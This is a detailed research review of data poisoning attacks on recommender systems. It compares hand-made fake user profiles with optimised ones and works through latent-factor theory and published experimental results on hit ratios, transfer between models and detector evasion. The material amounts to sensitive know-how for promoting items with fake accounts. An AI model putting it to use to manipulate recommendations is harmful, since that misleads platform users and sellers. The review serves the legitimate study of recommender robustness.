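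The attackers in these experiments also used attacks designed for other algorithms. The segment attack worked against the rule-based recommender as a side effect of its repeated likes. Cheng and Hurley (2009), in *Robustness Analysis of Model-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, argued that model-based methods had seemed robust only because nobody had attacked their specific weaknesses, and reported that attacks designed for k-means and a factor method outperformed traditional attacks. The hit ratios of 5% therefore measure how well pLSA and rules resist an attacker who doesn't know, or doesn't consider, what kind of recommender the site runs.

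## What theory says about hand-made profiles and trained models

An attacker who follows a hand-made recipe picks items by popularity, by genre or at random, regardless of which model the site has trained. The usual criticism is that these items are chosen without regard to the patterns the model has learned. The attacker doesn't consider which combinations of items would move the target towards real users in the model's learned space, or which users already have the target near the cutoff for their recommendation lists, where a small push would be enough. An example with two latent factors shows how much this can weaken an attack.

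### A two-factor example

Suppose a site records clicks and has two types of user, with factors (1, 0) and (0, 1). An item's predicted score is then its first factor for type-one users and its second factor for type-two users. No real user has clicked the target item, and an attacker adds fake users who all click it.

The example holds every user's factors fixed and fits only the target's, using the training formula for matrix factorisation with a penalty of 1. With the users fixed, this is known as ridge regression. If fake user $v$ has factors $p_v$, the target's factors $q$ minimise

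$$\sum_v\left(1-q^\top p_v\right)^2+\lVert q\rVert^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\Big(\sum_v p_vp_v^\top+I\Big)^{-1}\sum_v p_v$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Four fake users with mixed fillers, half from each type's favourites, have factors (0.5, 0.5) by assumption. The formula then gives $2q_1+q_2=2$ and $q_1+2q_2=2$, so the target's factors are (0.67, 0.67). Four fake users whose fillers are all type-one favourites have factors (1, 0), which gives $5q_1=4$ and $q_2=0$, so the target's factors are (0.8, 0). If an item needs a score of 0.75 to enter a list, the mixed attack does not put the target on anyone's list, while the focused attack puts it on every type-one user's list.

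| Fake profiles | Target's factors | Reached if a list takes 0.75 | Reached if a list takes 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mixed | (0.67, 0.67) | Nobody | Everybody |
| Four focused on type one | (0.80, 0) | Type one | Type one |
| Two focused on each type | (0.67, 0.67) | Nobody | Everybody |
| Six mixed | (0.75, 0.75) | Everybody | Everybody |

If the two types are equally common, the mixed attack raises the average score by 0.67 and the focused attack by 0.4. The mixed attack would therefore look stronger when measured by prediction shift, even though it reaches nobody.

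Mixing fillers has the same effect here as dividing the fake accounts equally between the two groups. That is a poor use of four accounts when lists take 0.75, but the best use when lists take 0.6. The attacker can't tell from the recipe which case applies. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* describes the same problem for individual users. A fifth fake account might barely change one person's chance of seeing the target but greatly change another's, so attackers who divide their accounts evenly use too many on some people and too few on others.

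The number of fake profiles needed also depends on how many clicks the target already has. If two type-one users have clicked it, its type-one score is 0.67 before the attack, and a single fake profile, mixed or focused, raises it to 0.75. A target without any clicks needs three focused profiles. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, found that items with few clicks were harder to promote. They suggested a similar reason, that such items lie further from real users in the learned space. Lam and Riedl had found that such items were easier to promote on user-based lists.

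### What the example leaves out

The biggest simplification is assuming the fake users' positions. Attackers choose the clicks, and training turns those clicks into factors. If the model placed someone with both tastes at (1, 1) instead of (0.5, 0.5), four mixed profiles would give the target only (0.44, 0.44). Adding more of them could never raise either score above 0.5, because 0.5 for each taste would already fully explain that user's click on the target.

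A model with an unused factor could also fit the fake clicks without raising the target's score for real users. With a third factor and the fake users at (0, 0, 1), the target's factors become (0, 0, 0.8), and its score for every real user is 0. An attack on a factor model therefore needs fillers that give the fake accounts tastes that real users share.

The example also ignores blanks, the items a user hasn't clicked, which many models for click data treat as weak evidence of no interest. In a test on artificial data, Tang and colleagues gave each click 20 times the weight of a blank. With that weighting and 100 real users of each type, none of whom has clicked the target, four focused profiles produce a type-one score of 0.44 and four mixed ones produce 0.28. Both scores are lower than before, but the focused attack's advantage grows from 20% to 56%.

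In a real system, retraining also changes the real users' factors and the scores of competing items. Users have dozens of factors and don't divide neatly into two types, so an attacker can't easily identify a group to target.

### The attack as two nested problems

An attacker with a model and enough computing time can search for good profiles instead of following a recipe. Tang and colleagues wrote this search as one optimisation problem inside another:

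$$\min_{\hat X}\ \mathcal L_{adv}\big(R_{\theta^*}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\Big(\mathcal L_{train}(X,R_\theta)+\mathcal L_{train}(\hat X,\hat R_\theta)\Big)$$

$X$ is the real clicks, $\hat X$ is the fake clicks, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $R_\theta$ and $\hat R_\theta$ are its predictions for real and fake users. The inner problem is the site's ordinary training on the combined data. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses fake clicks and judges them by the retrained model's predictions. An attacker who can't inspect the site's model solves both problems on a surrogate model.

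Trying every possibility is hopeless. Tang and colleagues' artificial data had 100 fake users and 300 items, which means 30,000 yes-or-no choices and $2^{30{,}000}$ possible attacks. Hit ratio is also awkward to optimise directly, since a tiny change in the fake data usually leaves every list as it was. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* states the attacker's problem as maximising hit ratio with a limited number of fillers, but then replaces the hit ratio with a smoother loss. Tang and colleagues used

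$$\mathcal L_{adv}=-\sum_{u}\log\frac{\exp(r_{u,t})}{\sum_i\exp(r_{u,i})}$$

which falls when the target $t$ scores higher for real users relative to all other items. The attacker starts with some fake data, trains the surrogate, calculates how a small change in each fake entry would affect the loss, adjusts the entries, turns them back into ones and zeros, and trains again. Tang and colleagues repeated this 50 times. A hand-made attack amounts to choosing $\hat X$ once and never checking the result.

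### The effect of retraining

The difficult step is calculating how a fake entry affects the loss. It can do so in two ways, which the chain rule separates:

$$\nabla_{\hat X}\mathcal L_{adv}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{adv}}{\partial\hat X}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{adv}}{\partial\theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\hat X}$$

The left-hand term covers the fake data's direct effect on predictions, if the data appears in the prediction formula, and the right-hand term covers its indirect effect through training. Tang and colleagues reported that the four earlier optimised attacks they reviewed all omitted the right-hand term, which amounts to assuming that retraining on fake data does not change the model.

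In most factor models, that omission would leave no effect to calculate, because predictions depend on the data only through the trained factors. Some earlier attacks therefore relied on models with an explicit solution that includes the data, like the ridge formula above. But if every user's factors stay fixed in that formula, the target's factors depend only on who clicked the target, so changing a fake user's fillers doesn't affect them. In the two-factor example, replacing mixed fillers with type-one favourites moves the fake users from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) and raises the type-one score from 0.67 to 0.8. A calculation that keeps the fake users' factors fixed misses this gain, which is the main reason for choosing fillers carefully.

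Tang and colleagues' claim that the missing term was "completely ignored" is slightly too strong for one of the four. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, did calculate how a fake rating changes trained factors, starting from the conditions that the factors satisfy when training has finished. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) accordingly describes the method as an approximation of the gradient. The approximation covers only the immediate effects. A fake user's rating of an item changes that user's factors and that item's factors, and everything else stays fixed, so the calculation leaves out the change that passes from a filler item to the fake user and on to the target item.

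Li and colleagues' early optimised attack on factor models drew each fake user's items at random and optimised only the ratings. It therefore chose its fillers the same way as Lam and Riedl's random attack.

Tang and colleagues' method stores the model after each training step, then works backwards through the steps to compute the gradient. Memory and computing time grow with the number of steps, so they also tried going back through only the last few. On the artificial data, using the last 5% of the steps produced about 65% as many hits as the full method. With a neural surrogate, the exact gradient unexpectedly did worse than some approximations, possibly because a little noise helped the search escape poor solutions. Even an exact gradient gives only the best small change to the current profiles, and repeating such changes may not lead to the best profiles overall.

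### The case against hand-made profiles

Critics make several independent objections to hand-made profiles. One is that the recipes for building them have no objective. Tang and colleagues argued that a rule can't maximise the attacker's goal if it never measures it, and that a recipe for one purpose is hard to adapt to another. For example, to demote a product, a bandwagon attacker needs a new recipe, while an optimising attacker changes one line of the loss function.

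Optimised attacks may pursue the wrong objective and so miss the users whose recommendation lists the target is close to entering. Tang and colleagues use a logarithmic loss, which improves as much when a user's probability for the target rises from 0.01% to 0.1% as when it rises from 1% to 10%, although only the second change is likely to put the target on the user's list. Li, Di and Chen criticised existing attacks as less effective because they concentrated on users with little interest in the target.

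Another objection is that hand-made profiles aren't tailored to the model. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* calls random and bandwagon attacks "algorithm-agnostic" and attributes their limited effectiveness to this. But an attacker can have a clear objective without a model. *Uplift Modeling* offers the number of three-step paths between a user and the target, which requires only the record of clicks. A path runs from the user to an item they have clicked, then to someone else who clicked it, then to the target. Across pairs of users and items, the number of paths had a rank correlation of 0.9998 with the scores from a matrix factorisation model. A path through a fake account may not raise a score as much as this correlation suggests, but an attacker can use the count to compare users without training anything.

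Path counts also show how fillers compete with the target. For a given user, a fake profile adds one path to the target for every filler the user has clicked. It adds the same number of paths to each filler the user hasn't clicked. A single profile therefore gives the target a lead over items outside the profile, but not over those fillers. If the attacker draws new fillers for each profile, the target gains from every profile while the other gains are spread across many items. Fillers that appear in every profile gain as much as the target does.

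Adding fillers to a profile creates more connections but also more competitors. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* found that attacks grew stronger as fake users clicked more items, up to a point, and then weakened, which the paper attributed to noise. Those were mainly optimised attacks, so competition and noise among fillers can affect optimised profiles as well as hand-made ones. An optimising attacker can at least compare results for different profile lengths.

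The remaining objection is that hand-made profiles are too alike. Random profiles can have similar factors even if they share no fillers, which is usually the case for two profiles with 33 random fillers each from a catalogue of 14,000 items. Random fillers reflect no consistent taste, so they average out to much the same position in the learned space, and every profile contains the target. When Tang and colleagues plotted fake users' positions in two trained models, random profiles formed clusters.

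A cluster of fake profiles mainly helps someone trying to detect the attack. It may also weaken the attack if the model gives the fake users a factor of their own, as in the three-factor version of the example. But similarity alone doesn't harm the attack. The four focused profiles in the two-factor example were identical, and rule-based recommenders respond only when many profiles repeat the same combination. Optimised profiles may cluster too. The profiles that Tang and colleagues optimised for a factor model did not cluster in that model, but they looked suspicious in a neural one.

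### Popular items

Popular items give a fake profile more overlap with real users, but that overlap is weak evidence of any particular taste. Suppose a tenth of a site's users are horror fans. A bestseller has been clicked by 60% of the fans and 50% of other users, and a cult horror film by 20% of the fans and 1% of other users. Adding the bestseller to a fake profile links it to 51% of all users, while adding the cult film links it to only 2.9%. But a click on the bestseller multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a horror fan by 1.2, while a click on the cult film multiplies them by 20. If clicks were independent, 17 such bestsellers would be needed to provide as much evidence as one cult film.

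In the two-factor example, an item that everybody clicks has factors near (1, 1). If a fake user clicks ten such items, ridge regression, again with a penalty of 1, puts that user at (0.48, 0.48), almost exactly where the mixed profiles are. Ten type-one favourites at (1, 0) would put the user at (0.91, 0), close to the focused profiles. A bandwagon profile is therefore a mixed attack, even when the attacker chooses every item deliberately.

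Trained models seem to store popularity separately from particular tastes. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) examined matrix factorisation and two graph-based recommenders on three real data sets. It used singular value decomposition, which splits a model's table of predictions into independent patterns, strongest first. The item weights in the strongest pattern had a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the items' popularity, so all the other patterns together account for less than 4% of the squared length of the popularity vector. A profile that reflected popularity exactly would therefore carry almost no information about the tastes in those other patterns. A profile of ten particular bestsellers may carry more, for instance if most of them are action films.

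In the ten-book shop, with ratings reduced to clicks, the bandwagon profile shares an average of 1.2 books with each customer and so adds an average of 1.2 new paths to the target, compared with 0.15 for a profile containing only the two horror titles. For a customer who has read both horror titles, however, the horror profile adds two. Bestsellers also compete with the target for places on lists. A customer who has read B but not A gets a new path to A as well as to T, although A already had far more paths. This competition is limited because 600 of the 1,000 customers have read A, and a site that recommends only unread books won't offer it to them again.

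Instead of using overall popularity, an attacker can look for items that are more popular with the intended audience than with other users. *IndirectAD* describes an attack that links the target to a "trigger" item, which is easier to promote and helps the target reach that audience. In one version, the attacker picks the item whose rank among the intended audience is furthest above its rank among other users. A film ranked 40th in the audience and 900th elsewhere would be preferred to one ranked first in both groups. This method helped in *IndirectAD*'s tests, though choosing the trigger by a trial round of optimisation on a surrogate model helped more. Overall popularity was still useful for making a shortlist. Searching the 500 most popular items instead of all 20,679 cut the selection time from 3.4 hours to about eight minutes and kept 95% of the hits.

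A bandwagon attacker might also hope to make the target look generally popular instead of linking it to a taste. The strongest pattern raises scores for nearly everyone, so an item that gained a large weight in it could enter many recommendation lists. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes PipAttack, which moves the target towards the region of the learned space where popular items gather. PipAttack optimises for that result. A bandwagon attack puts bestsellers and the target in the same fake profiles, which may pull them together but doesn't ensure that the target ends up close enough.

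### The case for simple recipes

Simple hand-made attacks need far less data and computing power than trained ones. Tang and colleagues criticized hand-made attacks for relying heavily on background knowledge, but their own attacker needs all or part of the site's interaction data, a surrogate model and enough computing power to retrain it repeatedly. On a site that records clicks, an attacker using random profiles needs only a list of items. The knowledge behind a hand-made attack is mostly its designer's understanding of how recommenders work, which an attacker can reuse on any site.

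Hand-made profiles also can't overfit a surrogate, because there is none. An optimised profile may exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that the site's model doesn't share. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* gives a bound for this risk. Let $\theta^*$ be the surrogate's parameters and $\theta^v$ those of the site's model, and suppose the distance between them is at most $\epsilon$. If the attack loss is smooth, with constant $L$, then

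$$\mathcal L_{atk}(\theta^v)\le\mathcal L_{atk}(\theta^*)+\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{atk}(\theta^*)\rVert+\frac{L\epsilon^2}{2}$$

Ordinary optimised attacks reduce only the first term on the right. The gradient in the second term measures how quickly the attack gets worse as the model changes. Suppose one set of fake profiles has a loss of 2.0 on the surrogate and a gradient of length 10, and a second set has a loss of 2.2 and a gradient of length 2. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and the same $L$, the first two terms add up to 3.0 for the first set and 2.4 for the second. The second set therefore has the better guarantee on other models, even though it does worse on the surrogate. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* accounts for this by optimising against the worst model near the surrogate.

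The assumption that the two models are close is doubtful. Models with different numbers of factors don't have comparable parameters. Models that make identical predictions can also have parameters that are far apart. Swapping the two factors of every user and item in the example moves each type-one user from (1, 0) to (0, 1) but changes no prediction. The bound explains why optimised profiles can fail on another model, but an attacker can't use it to predict whether they will.

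Avoiding a surrogate doesn't guarantee that a hand-made profile works on every model either. The best argument that it might is that most collaborative filtering models learn from which items the same people choose. *IndirectAD* uses this argument to explain why its attack carried over to models with different structures, since the link between trigger and target is in the data and not in any one model. The argument applies equally to a hand-made profile that puts the target next to well-chosen items. It is much weaker for random fillers, which create no consistent link, and Tang and colleagues found that the results of random profiles varied widely between models.

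An attacker can choose items well without a model. The focused attack in the two-factor example is a segment profile for click data, and it requires only a list of the group's favourites. The attacker still wouldn't know how many accounts it would take to get the target onto those users' recommendation lists, or whether the target was closer to entering another group's lists.

Even random profiles add clicks to the target, which may matter if it is an obscure item. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* uses a version of the Gowalla check-in data with 13,149 users and an average of 31 interactions per venue. An attack size of 1% gives the target 131 more interactions, about four times that average. If the model treated these like any other clicks, the target would gain some of the advantage that popular items have, even if the fillers contributed nothing. It would still have to outrank the most popular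 venues to appear on most people's lists.

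## Experiments comparing hand-made and optimised profiles on trained models

The theory explains why hand-made profiles might do badly against a trained model, but not how badly. An experiment can measure this by adding either hand-made profiles or the same number of optimised ones to the same data, retraining the recommender each time and counting the users who then see the target. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* made an early comparison of this kind in 2021. At the largest attack size, its optimised attack always reached more users than the better hand-made attack, ranging from an eighth more to eight times as many.

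### Four attacks on a neural recommender

The recommender was neural matrix factorisation (NeuMF), which combines the product of latent factors with a neural network that can learn more complicated relations between users and items. The researchers trained it on MovieLens-100K, MovieLens-1M (6,040 users and 3,706 films) and a sample from the music site Last.fm (701 users and 1,594 artists), all reduced to ones and zeros. Each fake profile contained the target and 30 fillers. Because neural training produces a slightly different model each time, they trained the recommender 30 times for each measurement and averaged the results.

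Their attack builds its profiles from a copy of the recommender. They train the copy with the extra goal of getting the target onto more lists, so that it approximates the recommender after a successful attack. They then fill each fake user's profile with the items that the copy predicts this user would like most. They lower the scores of items used in earlier profiles, which spreads the fillers over more of the catalogue. For comparison, they also ran Li and colleagues' older attack, which was designed for plain matrix factorisation.

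The table shows hit ratios for top-10 lists at an attack size of 5%. "Obscure" targets are items with fewer than 6 ratings in the first data set listed, 12 in the second and 10 in the third.

| Data and targets | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | Optimised for matrix factorisation | Optimised for NeuMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, any | 0.25% | 0.78% | 0.81% | 0.90% | 1.51% |
| MovieLens-100K, obscure | 0 | 0.25% | 0.24% | 0.33% | 2.06% |
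| Last.fm, any | 0.24% | 2.16% | 1.76% | 2.10% | 2.43% |
| Last.fm, obscure | 0.03% | 1.18% | 0.94% | 1.18% | 1.61% |
| MovieLens-1M, any | 0.17% | 0.69% | 0.80% | 0.60% | 0.99% |
| MovieLens-1M, obscure | 0 | 0.24% | 0.34% | 0.29% | 0.60% |

All the hit ratios are low. The eightfold advantage on MovieLens-100K means that 47 optimised accounts put an obscure film on the lists of about 19 people, while the same number of random accounts reached two. Even after the attack with random profiles, the film appeared on a smaller share of lists than the 0.6% expected if recommendations were picked at random. On MovieLens-1M, 302 optimised accounts reached about 60 people, and 302 bandwagon accounts reached about 48.

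The narrow lead on Last.fm may be due to chance. The averages differ by 0.27 percentage points over only ten targets, and the standard deviation between targets was about one point for both random and optimised profiles. On MovieLens-1M, the comparison may be slightly unfair to the optimised attack because the researchers generated five fake users at once to save time, which they acknowledged gives less control over the result.

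Li and colleagues' attack did worse than both hand-made attacks on ordinary MovieLens-1M targets, and no better than random profiles on Last.fm. The researchers attributed this to the neural part of NeuMF, which the older attack doesn't take into account. A simpler reason may be that the attack, in its original form, optimises only the ratings of randomly drawn items, and those ratings are lost when the data are reduced to ones and zeros. If the researchers kept the original design, they in effect gave NeuMF random profiles, which would explain why the attack's results are close to those for random profiles in most rows.

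In another test on MovieLens-100K, the fake profiles did not automatically include the target item. The hit ratio under the two hand-made attacks stayed at about 0.25%, the same as with no attack, so their filler items did not raise it without a click on the target. The optimised attack still raised it to 0.64%, but its profiles could include the target.

### A bandwagon with few popular items

The bandwagon column hardly tests popular-item profiles, because few of the fillers are bestsellers. The researchers took 10% of the fillers from the most popular tenth of the catalogue and 90% from the items left over. If "left over" means the other nine-tenths of the catalogue, a bandwagon profile with 30 fillers has three popular items, the same number that a random profile of that size has on average. If it includes the popular items not yet chosen, the bandwagon profile has five or six.

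On the two film data sets, the researchers also defined popularity as a film's average score instead of its number of ratings. Under this definition, a film with one five-star rating is more popular than a film with 500 ratings and an average of 4.4. A fake profile built from films with so few ratings has almost no overlap with real users.

A better bandwagon attack wouldn't necessarily have won. On Last.fm, where the researchers did count users, bandwagon profiles did slightly worse than random ones at all four attack sizes and for both kinds of target. This fits the argument that popular items carry little information about anyone's taste and compete with the target for places on lists, but it is weak evidence because the profiles contained so few popular artists. The experiment should have included a profile made mostly of popular items and a segment profile, which is the hand-made design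 with the best theoretical case against a factor model.

The same recipe has persisted. The "popular" attack in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, from 2026, also consists of 10% popular and 90% random items.

### Less data, a changed network and a detector

An optimised attack needs data to train on, so *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* tested attackers who see only 30% of the ratings in MovieLens-1M. The optimised attack's hit ratio fell only from 0.99% to 0.92%. The hit ratio for random profiles stayed at 0.69%, since they use no data about tastes. For bandwagon profiles it dropped from 0.80% to 0.60%, and the researchers concluded that this attack relies heavily on the observed data.

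That conclusion probably applies only to their version. With fewer ratings to average, more films have extreme scores that come from one or two people, so the list of "popular" films fills up with obscure ones. An attacker who copied titles from a box-office chart wouldn't have this problem.

The researchers also changed the number of layers in the site's neural network without telling the attacker. On MovieLens-100K, the optimised attack's hit ratio for obscure films was 1.41%, compared with 0.34% for bandwagon profiles, so its advantage shrank from about eightfold to fourfold. On Last.fm, hand-made attacks were more effective in some comparisons for ordinary targets. At an attack size of 0.5%, random profiles had a hit ratio of 0.20% and optimised ones 0.15%. At 1%, which is seven accounts, the optimised attack was the least effective of the four, but at 3% it was again the most effective.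 An extra layer is a small change compared with the differences between one site's recommender and another's.

In the last test, the operator removed suspicious accounts before training. The detector was trained on labelled examples of the same attack, which no real operator has. It missed 0.2% to 4% of the hand-made profiles and 23% to 38% of the optimised ones. With the optimised attack, it also wrongly flagged about 13% of genuine users, which few sites would accept. After the removals, a 5% attack gave hit ratios of about 0.2% for both hand-made attacks and 0.67% for the optimised attack, compared with 0.25% for the clean system. At attack sizes of 0.5% and 1%, the four attacks had practically the same effect.

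This test also shows how noisy the measurements are. The detector missed only about one in 470 random profiles in the 5% attacks and about one in 50 in the 0.5% attacks, and it removed hardly any real users, so NeuMF trained on almost the same data as without an attack. The hit ratios nevertheless differed, at 0.20% and 0.31%, so a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can arise with almost no fake profiles in the data. In the main experiment on ordinary MovieLens-100K targets, the hit ratios for all four attacks were between 0.28% and 0.34% at an attack size of 0.5%, which is too close to rank them. The optimised attack's lead at 5% is well above this level of noise.

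### From one kind of model to another

In 2020, Tang and colleagues tested a harder kind of transfer, from a surrogate model to recommenders of different types. They used check-in data from Gowalla, a service for recording places visited. Each attack added 131 fake accounts, an attack size of 1%, to promote five venues together. A hit meant that at least one of the five appeared in a user's top 50.

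The table shows the results of the attack that transferred best to other models. This attack was optimised on a matrix factorisation surrogate. "Popular" targets come from the 5% of venues with the most check-ins, and "obscure" ones come from the bottom half.

| Recommender under attack | Popular, before | Popular, after | Obscure, before | Obscure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (same as surrogate) | 10.1% | 14.1% | 0.05% | 1.83% |
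| Item-based autoencoder | 10.4% | 12.7% | 0.05% | 1.39% |
| NeuMF | 11.8% | 12.5% | 0.18% | 1.75% |
| Variational autoencoder | 9.6% | 16.8% | 0.25% | 1.14% |
| Metric learning | 11.6% | 16.0% | 0.19% | 1.74% |
| Item-based nearest neighbours | 15.0% | 25.5% | 0.69% | 1.94% |

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data and reconstructs it, and metric learning recommends the items closest to a user in the learned space. For popular targets, the attack worked better on three of the other recommenders than on the type it was optimised for. The largest gain was on item-based nearest neighbours, which have no latent factors. On NeuMF the gain was less than a percentage point. An attacker who saw good results on the surrogate could not have known which of these outcomes to expect.

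Random profiles, the only hand-made attack in these tests, gave erratic results, but not all optimised profiles were reliable either. Another optimised attack also used a matrix factorisation surrogate, but with a different training procedure and a calculation that left out the effect of retraining. It did much worse in most cases, so how well the attacker solves the optimisation problem can matter as much as whether the attacker optimises at all.

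Studies appear to disagree about obscure items because they measure gains differently. Tang and colleagues concluded that obscure items are harder to promote, and in percentage points, which matter more to a seller who wants customers, they mostly are. In these results, the matrix factorisation model's hit ratio rose by 3.9 points for popular venues and 1.8 for obscure ones, but the rise for obscure venues was 37-fold. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* compared multiples and reported larger effects for unpopular items.

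### Simple profiles in the newest comparisons

Some recent papers on stronger attacks still include random and popular-item profiles as baselines. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* has one of the largest comparisons, with three data sets and five recommenders. Every attack added 1% fake users, promoted five targets and limited each profile to the average length of a real one, which is between 33 and 57 items depending on the data set. The table gives hit ratios for top-20 lists in six of the 15 combinations of data set and recommender. LightGCN and SimGCL compute their factors from the graph of users and items. SimGCL also uses contrastive training, which teaches it to keep a user's factors similar when it adds random noise.

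| Data and recommender | No attack | Random | Popular | Tang and colleagues' attack | Best sharpness-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, matrix factorisation | 6.14% | 6.20% | 6.30% | 7.43% | 8.08% |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.16% | 4.18% | 4.91% | 6.63% |
| Gowalla, matrix factorisation | 1.19% | 1.17% | 1.23% | 1.35% | 1.63% |
| Gowalla, LightGCN | 0.99% | 1.15% | 1.32% | 1.65% | 2.14% |
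| Amazon books, matrix factorisation | 0.162% | 0.163% | 0.175% | 0.182% | 0.211% |
| Amazon books, SimGCL | 0.162% | 0.174% | 0.198% | 0.214% | 0.253% |

Popular profiles beat random ones in all 15 combinations, usually by less than the variation between runs. On most models, neither had much effect compared with no attack. On Gowalla, the fake accounts gave each target several times as many check-ins as an average venue has, but with random fillers this made no measurable difference to matrix factorisation. Extra clicks on a target seem to do little unless the accounts behind them resemble real users.

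The optimised attacks were clearly better than the hand-made ones, but their effects were also small on the largest data set, Amazon. It has 52,643 users, so an attack size of 1% means 526 fake accounts. On matrix factorisation, the best attack brought the targets to about 26 more people, and popular-item profiles brought them to about seven more.

Popular profiles did about as well as some of the more elaborate attacks. On Amazon books with SimGCL, they had a hit ratio of 0.198%, compared with 0.196% for AUSH, which trains a neural network to imitate real profiles, and 0.197% for DADA, a recent attack that optimises for easily influenced and varied users. They also did better in seven of the 15 combinations than CoVis, which computes its fake clicks for recommenders based on association rules. As with Li and colleagues' attack on NeuMF, profiles computed for the wrong kind of model may work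 no better than simple hand-made ones.

Tang and colleagues' attack still outperformed popular profiles when its surrogate model differed from the target recommender. Against a matrix factorisation recommender, the attack's hit ratio was 7.43% when optimised on matrix factorisation and 7.03% when optimised on LightGCN, compared with 6.30% for popular profiles.

Small differences in these results may not be meaningful, because two tables in the paper disagree on the hit ratio of SimGCL on MovieLens-1M without any attack. The first gives 1.52% and the second 2.42%. The tables use different surrogates, but the choice of surrogate can't affect a system that hasn't been attacked, so the gap must come from some unexplained difference in set-up or training. That difference had about as large an effect as the strongest attack in the first table, which raised the hit ratio from 1.52% to 2.44%.

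### Hand-made profiles that beat optimised ones

Simple attacks did much better in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* by Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025). Their own attack uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise step by step into the latent factors of a plausible user. The target item and a real user who chose it guide this process. Another term in the training objective keeps the fake users apart from one another, because tight clusters are easy to spot.

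The diffusion attack was tested on five recommenders with MovieLens-100K, MovieLens-1M and data from Douban, a Chinese review site, using 1% fake users and five target items. For unpopular targets, it had the highest top-50 hit ratio in all 15 combinations of recommender and dataset. Its margin over the better of the random and bandwagon attacks ranged from about 5% to nearly fourfold.

No attack consistently came second. The better hand-made attack beat CLeaR, an optimised attack, in ten of the 15 combinations and tied with it in one. It beat GSPAttack, which optimises profiles on a graph-based surrogate, in eight. A real attacker wouldn't know in advance which hand-made attack would do better, but bandwagon profiles alone beat each of these optimised attacks in seven combinations. CLeaR was designed for recommenders with contrastive training, such as SimGCL, but on SimGCL a hand-made attack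 beat it on all three data sets, and on Douban bandwagon profiles had more than twice its hit ratio (1.10% against 0.48%).

In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, CLeaR beat both simple attacks in every combination. This may be partly because its attackers could use all the real interactions, while Qiao and colleagues trained their attack models on a random quarter of the data. An optimised attack may lose its advantage when trained on so little data, although the 2021 attack on NeuMF was almost as effective with 30% of the ratings. The two studies also used different targets, list lengths and mostly different recommenders.

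The figures from Qiao and colleagues may also contain errors. Their second measure, which gives less credit for a target further down the list, can't exceed the hit ratio under the usual definitions, but it does in almost every MovieLens-1M result and most Douban results. They don't report the variation between runs for these results either. Many of the wins and losses are by a few hundredths of a percentage point, so the count shows that simple profiles were competitive with established attacks, not that they were better.

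Bandwagon profiles, which include popular items, beat random ones in ten of the 15 combinations of dataset and recommender. On Douban the difference was sometimes large, such as 0.52% against 0.03% on one recommender. On MovieLens-100K, however, random profiles did better on two of the five recommenders, and on one recommender the targets appeared on fewer lists under both simple attacks than with no attack.

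### Ten fake accounts

An attack size of 1% requires few fake accounts in a film data set but 10,000 on a site with a million users. *IndirectAD* therefore tested its trigger-item attack at sizes of 0.1% or less. In the main test, on Amazon book data with about 22,000 users, ten fake accounts raised the target's top-20 hit ratio from zero to 1.14% within a group of users with similar tastes. Tang and colleagues' attack, the closest baseline, left the ratio at zero.

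The number of people reached is again tiny. The main results for this group are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that 1.14% means 12 of 1,050 people. That is a good result for ten accounts, and much better per account than in the other Amazon experiment, where 526 accounts reached 26 more people, though the data and targets were different. When the intended audience was a random third of all users, with no common taste, the hit ratio was 0.40%.

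The baseline's score of zero isn't stable either. A later test in the same paper appears to use the same random audience and recommender, but there Tang and colleagues' attack scored 0.31% and the new one 0.74%. The new attack still has a clear lead, but by a factor of 2.4.

On MovieLens-1M, the attacker had three accounts, and the measured gains are hard to distinguish from chance. With a variational autoencoder, the hit ratio rose from 6.41% to 6.72%, but a second measurement of the same system without an attack gave 7.04%.

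*IndirectAD* included no random or bandwagon attack, so it can't show that hand-made profiles fail at this scale. Its results do suggest a hand-made design worth testing. When the attacker chose the trigger by comparing its popularity inside and outside the audience, instead of by trial optimisation, the hit ratio on matrix factorisation was 0.53%, compared with 1.14% for the full attack and zero for the baseline. In the later test, the hit ratio fell from 0.74% to 0.40% when only 30% of the fake profiles contained both the trigger and the target. An attacker could choose the trigger by popularity and pair it with the target without a surrogate. But these tests still optimised the rest of each profile, so they don't show how much those two steps would achieve alone.

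### How equal the comparisons were

All these experiments gave the competing attacks the same number of accounts, but not all of them kept profile lengths equal. The attacks on NeuMF all used 30 fillers, and *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* set the same length limit for every attack. Tang and colleagues didn't state a limit for their Gowalla tests. In their test on artificial data, a threshold determined how many items each fake user clicked, so the optimised profiles could be longer or shorter than the random ones.

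Both studies tuned their optimised attacks more than the hand-made ones. The researchers who attacked NeuMF chose a different setting for spreading the fillers on each data set, from 0.3 to 0.9, and *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* searched five values of its main parameter. Neither study varied the share of popular items in the hand-made profiles. The NeuMF study also varied the number of fillers from 10 to 50. On MovieLens-100K, this hardly affected the hand-made attacks, while the optimised attack did best with 20 fillers, so the default of 30 didn't favour it there.

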